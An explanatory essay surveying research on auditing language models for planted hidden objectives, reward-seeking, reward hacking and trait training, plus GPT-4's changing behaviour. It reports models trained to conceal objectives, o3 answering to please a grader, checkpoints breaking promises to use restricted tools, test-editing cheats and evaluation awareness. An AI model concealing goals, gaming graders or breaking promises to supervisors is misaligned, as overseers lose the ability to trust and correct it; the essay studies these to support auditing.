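*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Anthropic, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

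### A model that tries to please reward models

The model's hidden aim was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. Auditors might have guessed a real bias, such as favouring long answers, so the researchers invented 52 biases. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even in dishes where it doesn't belong.

The model learned about the biases from synthetic documents that presented them as facts about reward models. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and finally not to reveal its objective when asked.

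The researchers held back the other five biases to test what the model had learned. The training data described these five, but no training example rewarded the model for acting on them. If the model had learned only 47 separate habits, it would have been unlikely to show the other five. It showed them too, which suggests that it had learned to act on whatever it believed reward models rated highly.

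An investigator who looked only for training examples that resemble those five biases would find none. To explain the behaviour, the investigator would have to connect a document describing the bias with the training on quite different biases that had taught the model to act on such documents. Blank and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Olmo 3, which learned to cave from data that contained no examples of caving.

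### What the four teams could see

None of the teams knew the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Their task was to find any worrying behaviour and its cause.

Between them, the successful teams attacked the model with unusual prompts, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal signals into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. If a feature related to reward models is active while the model writes a recipe, an auditor has a reason to search the training data for mentions of reward models, which the recipe alone would not suggest.

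The training data was an unusually direct source because it included the documents describing the biases. An auditor who searched it for "chocolate" could find a text explaining that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The team that could only query the model could notice the same odd recipes, but it had no documents to search.

Only the team without access failed, which fits the idea that access matters, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance it would be that team. The team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure can't show which it needed more.

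The planted cause was also much simpler than most real ones. A single objective explained dozens of odd habits, and the training data described those habits in plain English. The teams knew there was something to find, whereas OpenAI's testers, who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off in April 2025, had to decide whether to investigate at all. A team that expects a hidden objective may find one even in an ordinary model, and the exercise couldn't test for this error because the only model it used had a planted objective.

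### Fifty-six more models and an automated investigator

Human auditors can't repeat an audit of the same model, because they already know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent in *AuditBench*, which starts afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deference to mistaken users and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and trained the models in two ways not to confess, which gave 56 models.

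The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In every set-up it could chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. The table shows some of the 13 set-ups.

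| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A helper model writes many pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's messages instead of its own replies | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target must begin its replies with chosen words | 51.6% |
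| Any of these three without a helper | The investigator has to write the inputs itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A change to the target's internal signals is meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the target's internal signals. Tools that used these signals helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools made the investigator slightly less successful. Honesty steering hurt the investigation partly because the steered models confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

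User sampling can reveal something about the training data even when the investigator has none of it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had introduced the technique in their own audit, reasoning that a model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but with user sampling, a model that had learned the behaviour from example conversations wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training data had. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on this model and in 15 of 16 on a model taught the same behaviour with documents.

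The success of an investigation depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Models taught with documents and given the milder training against confession were the easiest to investigate, with an average success rate of 51.3% across the tools. The rate was 22.2% for models taught with example conversations and given the stronger training, and for these models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An audit that works on one model may therefore fail on another whose behaviour was planted differently. The model in the 2025 audit had learned its biases from documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

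Sheshadri and colleagues never gave the investigator the training data, so their results don't show how much it would have helped. They have released both the models and the data, so another team could now test the investigator with and without the data. The investigator also only had to name the behaviour, not explain its origin. A correct report of flattery counted as a success whether the model had learned it from conversations or from documents. And because every model had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

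Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal signals. Habits that develop over months of ordinary post-training may leave no such mark. In another auditing game, access to prompts alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, consistent with the fourth team's failure.

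### Turning comparisons into readable features

The auditors could search for a text that described the hidden biases, but ordinary preference data contains no such description. In its goblin audit, OpenAI instead searched for two words that its staff already suspected. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't require investigators to know in advance what to look for.

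It first turns each answer into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small sparse autoencoder then learns to express these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of the quality it represents. In the cactus example, one feature might be strongly positive because answer A gives direct advice, and another negative because answer B compliments the user.

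At this stage the features are only numbers, so for each feature GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which it has a large value and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then judges 300 other pairs using only that description, and the researchers discard the feature if the judgements don't match its values. On average, they keep about 20 of the 32 features.

Finally, the researchers estimate how each surviving feature relates to the raters' choices:

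P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a + b × z + c × L)

Here z is the feature's value, L is the difference in length between the answers, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the data. Including L prevents a feature from looking important merely because it goes with longer answers. Both z and L are scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, so raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of A being chosen by e^b. In Community Alignment, one of the datasets, b is −0.37 for answers written as prose instead of lists, which gives a multiplier of about 0.69. An even chance of being chosen would fall to about 41%.

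Descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. Across all features, the average correlation between a feature's values and the judgements made from its description was only 0.33, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading the underlying examples before drawing conclusions. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, which allows a better check. The rater's reason matched at least one of the active features in 60% of these cases, but randomly chosen inactive features matched 33% of the time.

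### What the public datasets reward

The team analysed seven public datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding. The table gives a few of the results. Each figure is the percentage-point change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has the quality, after allowing for length.

| Dataset | Quality of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
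| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

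The two datasets gave conflicting results on refusals. In HH-RLHF, answers that complied with a violent or illegal request tended to lose, while in Chatbot Arena refusals did badly. When the team read the Arena examples behind the refusal feature, many refusals were appropriate and the winning answers were often sexual or otherwise harmful. Developers commonly mix datasets for preference training, and mixing these two would train a reward model both to favour and to penalise refusals of the same kind of request. The finished chatbot's behaviour might then depend on the proportions of the mix, which a description of the training method could easily omit.

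The figure for sustainability is correct but easy to misinterpret. Raters probably disliked irrelevant advice about sustainability rather than sustainability itself. In one example, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer suggests renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. About 75% of the raters also described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, which makes it less likely that they didn't care about the environment. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

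Movva and colleagues don't claim that their features caused the raters' choices. A reward model can learn from a correlation regardless of what caused it, so the method is more useful for predicting what a model may learn than for finding out what people wanted.

The choice of candidate answers also limits what raters can teach. PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in tone and in whether they would discuss a subject at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content. If every candidate answer flatters the user equally, the raters cannot show that they dislike flattery. Checking for this problem doesn't require the raters' choices, so a developer could do it before paying for them.

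In some datasets, the readable features leave much of what determines the choices unexplained, and an investigator who relied on them would miss it. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, a reward model trained on the Arena data scored 0.716 and the readable features scored 0.700. For HH-RLHF the scores were 0.789 and 0.587, so the features captured only about 30% of what the reward model had learned beyond guessing.

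Where the data identifies individual raters, as Community Alignment does, the method can also recover some of the disagreement that a single reward score hides. Raters in that dataset were by far the most divided over the use of prose instead of lists, which they disliked overall, although an estimated 18% preferred it.

### Relabelling 1,000 comparisons

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the Arena comparisons about refusals affected what a reward model learns. They took the examples in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the recorded choices so that the refusals won, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, a model trained on the original data scored only 8.9% because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 choices raised accuracy to 46.2%. Scores in other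 areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

The team changed the suspected data and trained again, which gives much better evidence than a correlation. But they did not train a chatbot with the resulting reward model, so the evidence applies only to the reward model. Earlier work had found that RLHF on Arena data makes chatbots less safe, so the same change would plausibly make them safer. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 can be a poor guide to how a policy trained with it turns out.

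The reversed choices also no longer show what people preferred, because Arena's users voted for the unsafe answers and the researchers overruled them. That is a reasonable decision about how a chatbot should behave, but a developer who makes it ought to report it, since anyone who retrained from the original votes would get a different model.

The same edit changed Arena's public ranking of chatbots, which depends on these votes. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

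All of this requires the text of both answers and the recorded choice between them, but not the finished chatbot's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish such comparisons for their current chatbots, though their own staff could run the analysis.

An alternative is to summarise a dataset as a short list of written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose principles from the raters' comparisons, then tests whether a model that follows them makes the same choices as the raters. Some of the test data was synthetic and followed known principles, so the researchers could check the proposed principles against them, much as the audit could check its findings against the planted objective. The method tests how well the principles predict choices, and doesn't involve training a chatbot on altered data.

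Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features and ten principles from each dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 were significantly related to the raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured the preference for unsafe answers in the Arena data. The principles tended to be broad, such as favouring direct answers with specifics, a preference found in many datasets that therefore explains little about any one of them.

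### Reward models built from readable features

A developer can build a reward model from named parts instead of interpreting the data after collecting it. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2024), Go, Korbak and colleagues use a language model to score each answer on qualities chosen in advance, then fit a simple regression to preference data to set the weight of each quality. If directness has a weight of 0.8 and flattery a weight of 0.3, the weights show that flattery raises the reward and by how much. Setting flattery's weight to zero changes the scores immediately, without retraining the reward model.

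Showing that flattery in the finished chatbot came from that weight would still require another round of training. Go and colleagues found that their reward models picked better answers than conventional reward models did and were harder to exploit, but choosing among answers doesn't change the chatbot that wrote them.

Feature names can also give false confidence. A language model rates how flattering an answer is, and that rating is no easier to inspect than an ordinary reward score. A fixed list of features may leave out the one that matters. For example, someone listing desirable qualities for OpenAI's Nerdy personality would not have thought to include mentions of goblins.

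Movva and colleagues instead find the features in the data and let a developer choose which ones to adjust for each person. They fitted individual weights for prose versus lists but did not adjust for political qualities, to avoid telling people only what they already believe. With up to 16 conversations per rater, this improved the prediction of that rater's choices by only about one percentage point, but the developer knows exactly what was adjusted.

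### Tracing one answer back to the comparisons

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer by looking for the preference examples that led to its high reward. Their method needs the preference data, the reward model and the policy, so outsiders could use it only on an open model.

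A reward model usually computes its score in a last, simple layer from a list of internal features. Write f(x,y) for those features, given prompt x and answer y. Each training comparison supplies a difference, d, between the features of the preferred answer and those of the rejected one. The method looks for a small set of comparisons whose differences, when averaged with suitable weights, match the features of the answer in question:

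f(x,y) ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Because the last layer is linear, an exact match means that the answer's score is the same weighted average of the comparisons' score gaps. If three comparisons have gaps of 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the answer scores 2.15. Many sets of comparisons might fit, so the method picks one whose members lie close to the answer. If no set fits exactly, the method instead explains the nearest point that some set can reach.

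By the earlier formula for the best policy, a model may give an answer often because the starting model already did, even if the answer's reward was mediocre. Liu and colleagues are therefore wrong to reason that the answer must have had a high reward because the policy gave it. If the reward was mediocre, the method would still produce a list of comparisons that looked like an explanation.

They also use the explanations to repair the model. They train the reward model to assign a lower probability to the raters' choices in the identified comparisons, a technique called unlearning. They then use the altered reward model to fine-tune the chatbot on the prompts it had answered badly, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to other prompts close to what they were. They report that this improves the results of RLHF.

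This changes the suspected cause, but it is a less direct test than retraining from the start without the comparisons. Unlearning pushes the reward model away from what an example taught, which goes further than never showing it the example. The chatbot also gets extra practice on the prompts it had failed. Nautiyal's attribution rankings looked convincing until they were compared with a control, and this improvement would also need one before it could be credited to the explanation. The researchers could unlearn the same number of random comparisons and measure how much the chatbot improves.

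### Measuring the pressure during training

Preference data can't show everything that happens during reinforcement learning, because the policy learns from its own answers. A trait may spread even if the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose a chatbot jokes in half of its answers, and mentions goblins in 30% of the joking answers and 2% of the others, which is 16% overall. If training rewards jokes until 80% of answers contain one, and nothing else changes, the chatbot will mention goblins in 24.4% of its answers. An investigator who compared only the chatbots from before and after training might well conclude that the reward favoured goblins.

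Apollo Research and its co-authors measure such training pressures with a framework they call Trait Selection Decomposition, which they checked on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Apollo is mainly interested in misaligned traits, and it hopes that developers who know which pressure produced a trait can remove that pressure instead of suppressing the trait.

In the goblin example, such a measurement would require the answers the model wrote during training, their rewards and a way to recognise each trait. A developer who discards the sampled answers can't recover them from the final weights. Even with a full record, the measured pressure is only a possible cause until someone removes it and repeats the run, preferably with several seeds. For the joking chatbot, that would mean retraining without the reward for jokes and counting the goblins in its answers.

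## Two laboratory findings retested on open models

Outsiders can't retrain OpenAI's commercial models with a suspected reward removed, but they can check whether a finding about such a model also holds in one they can download. In December 2026, researchers retested two results this way. OpenAI had published both that summer, one of them jointly with Apollo Research. The joint study found that reinforcement learning made a model favour whatever its grader rewards, but a retest on Olmo 3 did not reproduce this. The other study found that training on traits such as honesty broadly improved a model's behaviour. A retest got the same result on one open model and much weaker results on two others.

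These training runs rely more on RLVR and AI-graded rewards than on human ratings, but the findings are just as hard to replicate. As with human feedback, researchers can't tell from the final weights which answers earned a reward, and OpenAI has released little of the data, tasks or graders for either study. An automated grader would be easier to reuse than a group of contractors, but only if the developer released it.

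### Following the task or the grader

A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to work out what its grader (any automated process that scores its output) checks and do that instead. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. The team's shorter account on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives an example where they behave differently. A user asked a late checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

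Prompts like this are an unreliable test, because capable models often suspect one. GPT-5.5 recognised a similar conflict as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. The team therefore changes what a model believes by training it further. ("Believes" means here only that the model repeats a claim when asked and can act on it.)

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks without changing how the program runs. The team invents a world in which the grader rewards double quotes and users prefer single ones. A language model turns each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, totalling roughly 10 million tokens. One copy of the model under test trains on both sets of documents, and another trains on versions with the two preferences swapped. The documents describe only what each party prefers, because if they showed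 AI models following a preference, the copies might simply imitate those models.

Both copies then write code, and the team counts how often each uses double quotes:

grader gap = rate when the grader rewards double quotes − rate when the grader rewards single quotes

With rates of 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero.

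The method works only if the two parties disagree. In early experiments, the team planted one preference at a time and got confusing results. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must support the law.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please every time. On three other tests, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The team blames that model's training, since GPT-OSS-120B had favoured the grader to begin with. That is plausible, but a measurement biased towards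 the grader would give the same result. Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids most of this problem, because a constant bias in the documents would affect every checkpoint.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3's capabilities, without safety training. They used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Four parties make six pairs, and each pair needs two copies for each choice, so every checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned models.

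Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents, which should have widened those gaps too. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on the short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other tests, and the team doesn't know why.

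A further experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but to get the access rights it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

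| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing didn't cause its dishonesty. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly keep its promise. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length. On a test that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports, the two sets of documents also produced a much larger gap at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

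The team then measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In GPT-OSS-120B, this training raised the average grader gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already noticed that the GPT-OSS model learned to cheat more readily, which mildly supports the measurement.

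All the evidence of a trend during ordinary training comes from one run of one model family. Each reported rate also comes from a single fine-tuning. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by only 4 to 6 points, though the five training sets shared more than 80% of their documents. Variation that small could not produce a gap of 78 points. But the repeats varied only the documents, so they can't show whether OpenAI would see the same trend if it trained o3 again.

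### No effect in Olmo 3

A participant in ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, ran the retest and reported it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026). The retest used Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute publishes checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not replicate. vigji released the code, the synthetic documents, the fine-tuned adapters (small sets of added weights) and every test output. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can examine the o3 checkpoints this way.

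The result has several possible explanations, although the post's title ends with "No". The o3 finding may be false. Reward-seeking may appear only in larger models, or only after longer training or on different tasks. The retest may also have been unable to detect it.

Given the published account of the o3 study, its finding is very unlikely to be due to chance variation in the sampled answers or to a general change in how o3 responds to any authority. The finding could still be peculiar to that one training run, and testing Olmo can't rule that out. The Olmo result counts mainly against a broader claim, that RLVR reliably makes models seek reward. Højmark and colleagues did suggest that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main driver, and thought their single run was probably indicative of others. If the retest was sound, it shows that RLVR doesn't always make models seek reward,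 but it may still do so often.

Scale is harder to assess because OpenAI has not disclosed o3's size. Size alone doesn't seem to determine the gap, since Kimi K2.5 is much larger than GPT-OSS-120B but had almost no gap before Redwood's training. This comparison is doubtful, though, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company. Adapting the documents for Olmo raises the same problem. Size could also affect the measurement. Højmark and colleagues expect larger models to have a clearer concept of a grader, so a small model might show no gap because its concept of what the documents describe is vague.

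Differences in the training tasks are another possible explanation that the published descriptions don't rule out. Redwood's models had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, and their gaps grew. If o3's tasks had more exploitable flaws than Olmo's, o3 would have had more to gain from studying its grader. Outsiders can't check this because o3's tasks, unlike Olmo's, are not public.

Another retest suggests that the tasks and set-up matter. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on its own in-house coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotage. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, this effect was strong and consistent across Anthropic's tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce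 it with Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on public programming problems. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment varied with the set-up. One of the most misaligned was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had also trained on synthetic documents. Olmo can therefore learn to exploit a grader when the tasks make this possible, and measuring the grader gap in such a model would test whether vigji's result depends on the tasks.

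The amount of training may also matter. The forum post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models by the UK AI Security Institute and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The models share a base model and all their later training data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. Its outputs contained roughly twice as many mentions of possibly being under evaluation. Suspecting a test is different from trying to please a grader, but both require some notion of who is checking the answer. An effect that is absent after a short run could therefore appear after a longer one.

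Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. In early versions, models could state the planted preference when asked but often failed to use it when writing code. They partly fixed this by leaving out ordinary web text, which had kept the new beliefs from appearing in unrelated conversations. Even the final recipe gave low recall on some tasks.

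A retest can also miss a modest effect by chance. Suppose it compares two checkpoints, with 300 answers from each of the four fine-tuned copies and rates near 50%. Each rate has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The change in the gap combines all four rates, so its standard error is about 5.8 points. A rise of less than about 11 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise, and the 13-point rise in Kimi K2.5 would only just be detectable.

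Outsiders can check the quality of the retest, though not o3's size or tasks. With vigji's files, they can see whether the Olmo copies had learned the planted preferences and whether their output mentioned those preferences during coding. The most useful check would be to run the method on an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader, as a positive control. If the method detected a gap in that model but none after ordinary RLVR, a weak retest would be a much less likely explanation for the null result.

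### Training on good behaviour in one domain

OpenAI's other finding concerned a more welcome side effect of reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether rewarding good conduct in some situations improves it in unrelated ones. They were building on evidence that models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in general.

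They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote realistic conversations that each tested one trait in one domain, along with criteria for judging the answers. In a similar case from the evaluations, a student lost the data from a laboratory experiment 45 minutes before the report was due. A model with only standard training offered typical-looking values to include, labelled as illustrative. The trait-trained model told the student to hand in an incomplete report and explain what had happened.

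The trait conversations made up only 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. A baseline model was trained with the same amount of computation but only on the standard data. The trait model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice that the team had not built for this training. Its scores averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

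Two further models were trained to check whether the gains appeared only because the tests resembled the training data. One was trained on trait conversations about health alone, and it still improved on tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, where cheating is the only way to pass, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%. The other was trained on no health or science conversations but gave better health advice. The paper's error bars reflect variation between answers, not between training runs. Still, three models trained on different trait data all improved on most of their tests, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the results.

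The team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This model showed no significant improvement on ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven, so the conversations alone did not produce the effect.

### A retest with different data

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, wanted to repeat the study but did not know the details of OpenAI's data and training environments, so they made their own synthetic conversations. They mixed these with open tasks that have checkable answers, such as medical exam questions. They trained their main model, GPT-OSS-20B, for 100 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 51,200 answers over the 100 steps. Like vigji, they released their code and data, and they also released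 the trained models.

Trait training improved GPT-OSS-20B in domains left out of the training and on separate alignment tests. It also made the model more resistant to prompts that told it to play a harmful character. OpenAI had found the same resistance. A prompt that encouraged bad medical advice lowered its baseline's score by 25 points on average, but lowered the trait model's by only about 12. The results were much weaker on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and on Inkling-2-Small.

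Samyani and Jozdien offer two explanations for the weaker results. Their synthetic data may not have been good enough to teach these models much, and the newer models may have had less room to improve. Test scores can help check the second explanation. In OpenAI's health-only experiment, the score on one set of alignment questions rose only 4.3 points, from 94% to 98.3%, but this closed about 72% of the gap to a perfect score. The gain of 26.4 points on impossible coding tasks closed only 31% of the gap. If the newer models gained few points but closed a similar share of the gap, lack of room would explain the weak results. If they had plenty of room and still barely improved, the data or the models' earlier training would be a likelier cause.

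Because the retest used new conversations, an accident in how OpenAI wrote its own is unlikely to fully explain the success on GPT-OSS-20B. The result therefore supports the general claim that rewarding traits like these can improve behaviour outside the training domains. The support is limited, though, because GPT-OSS-20B is itself an OpenAI model. Its earlier post-training may have prepared it to respond well, and the weaker results on the other two models are consistent with that.

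The success can't show which of the 15 traits mattered in OpenAI's own model, or whether the other 95% of the training helped or hindered them. Two models can also improve for different reasons. One might have become more truthful, while the other learned a cautious tone that graders like. A retest needs its own version of OpenAI's helpfulness control to show that the reward for traits also caused the improvement in GPT-OSS-20B. The success also doesn't show that trait training is why any released version of ChatGPT behaves well, since the study compared experimental models.

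A retest can also repeat a mistake in the original study along with its finding. If AI graders generally prefer hedged answers or refusals, training a model against one grader could raise its scores from others, whether the data came from OpenAI or someone else. OpenAI's trait model did refuse more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of answers on the alignment tests against 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats against 1.5%. But the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team compared only answers where neither model refused, so refusals can explain at most part of the improvement.

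Reward-seeking is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model that had learned to please graders would also do well on tests of honesty, because it would expect graders to reward honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues consider the related possibility that their model had become better at recognising tests. On 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, which should look less like tests, the trait model still won 14, but by a smaller average margin of 3.6 points. This is evidence of a real improvement, but part of the larger gain on the other evaluations could still depend on the model recognising a test.

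The promise experiment could distinguish honesty from reward-seeking. Researchers would give one copy of a trait-trained model documents in which the grader rewards finishing no matter what, and give another copy the reverse. An honest model should keep its promise in both cases. Outsiders can't try this on OpenAI's trait model, but they can on the version of GPT-OSS-20B that Samyani and Jozdien released. Højmark and colleagues used the same base model for their five repeated runs, so researchers could build on that work.

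## GPT-4's changing answers and studies of models that no longer exist

Anyone can download the GPT-OSS-20B models from the trait retest and run the same tests on them years from now. But much published research on chatbots uses commercial models, which their developers can change or withdraw before anyone repeats a test. The best-known dispute over such a change began in 2023, when GPT-4 seemed to lose the ability to recognise prime numbers within three months.

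### Five hundred primes

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered through its API. They told each version to think step by step and asked it whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse to save money, which the company denied, and they took the result as confirmation.

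Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They then tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers with no factor below 30, so that the last digit wouldn't give the answer away. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-4's usual guess had changed, but neither version could really tell whether a number was prime.

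The revised paper, from October 2023, added 500 random composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The table shows how the choice of numbers affects the result. The last row is calculated from the first two, given that about 11% of the whole numbers in that range are prime.

| Numbers in the test | March version correct | June version correct | GPT-4 seems to have become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | Far worse |
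| 500 random composites | 70.4% | 99.8% | Much better |
| Both sets together | 84.0% | 51.1% | Much worse |
| Whole numbers picked at random | 73% | 89% | Better |

The June version comes out ahead on any list with fewer than about 24% primes.

The revised paper's composites were easier, which may explain why the March version got 70.4% of them right even though the reply found that it called nearly all composites prime. About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the combined test, as the March version did. The matching score doesn't prove that the March version worked this way. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. But it also wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, and it declared 19,997 prime after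 listing the possible divisors without showing any division.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Capabilities come mainly from the expensive initial training, while developers change behaviour cheaply and often through fine-tuning. On this view, GPT-4 could have kept its capabilities but stopped displaying some of them.

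The lengths of the answers support this. On the prime test, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step and answered only yes or no. GPT-3.5 had a different problem in March, when it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the conclusion that the number was prime. By June it usually reasoned first, and its score on the combined test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

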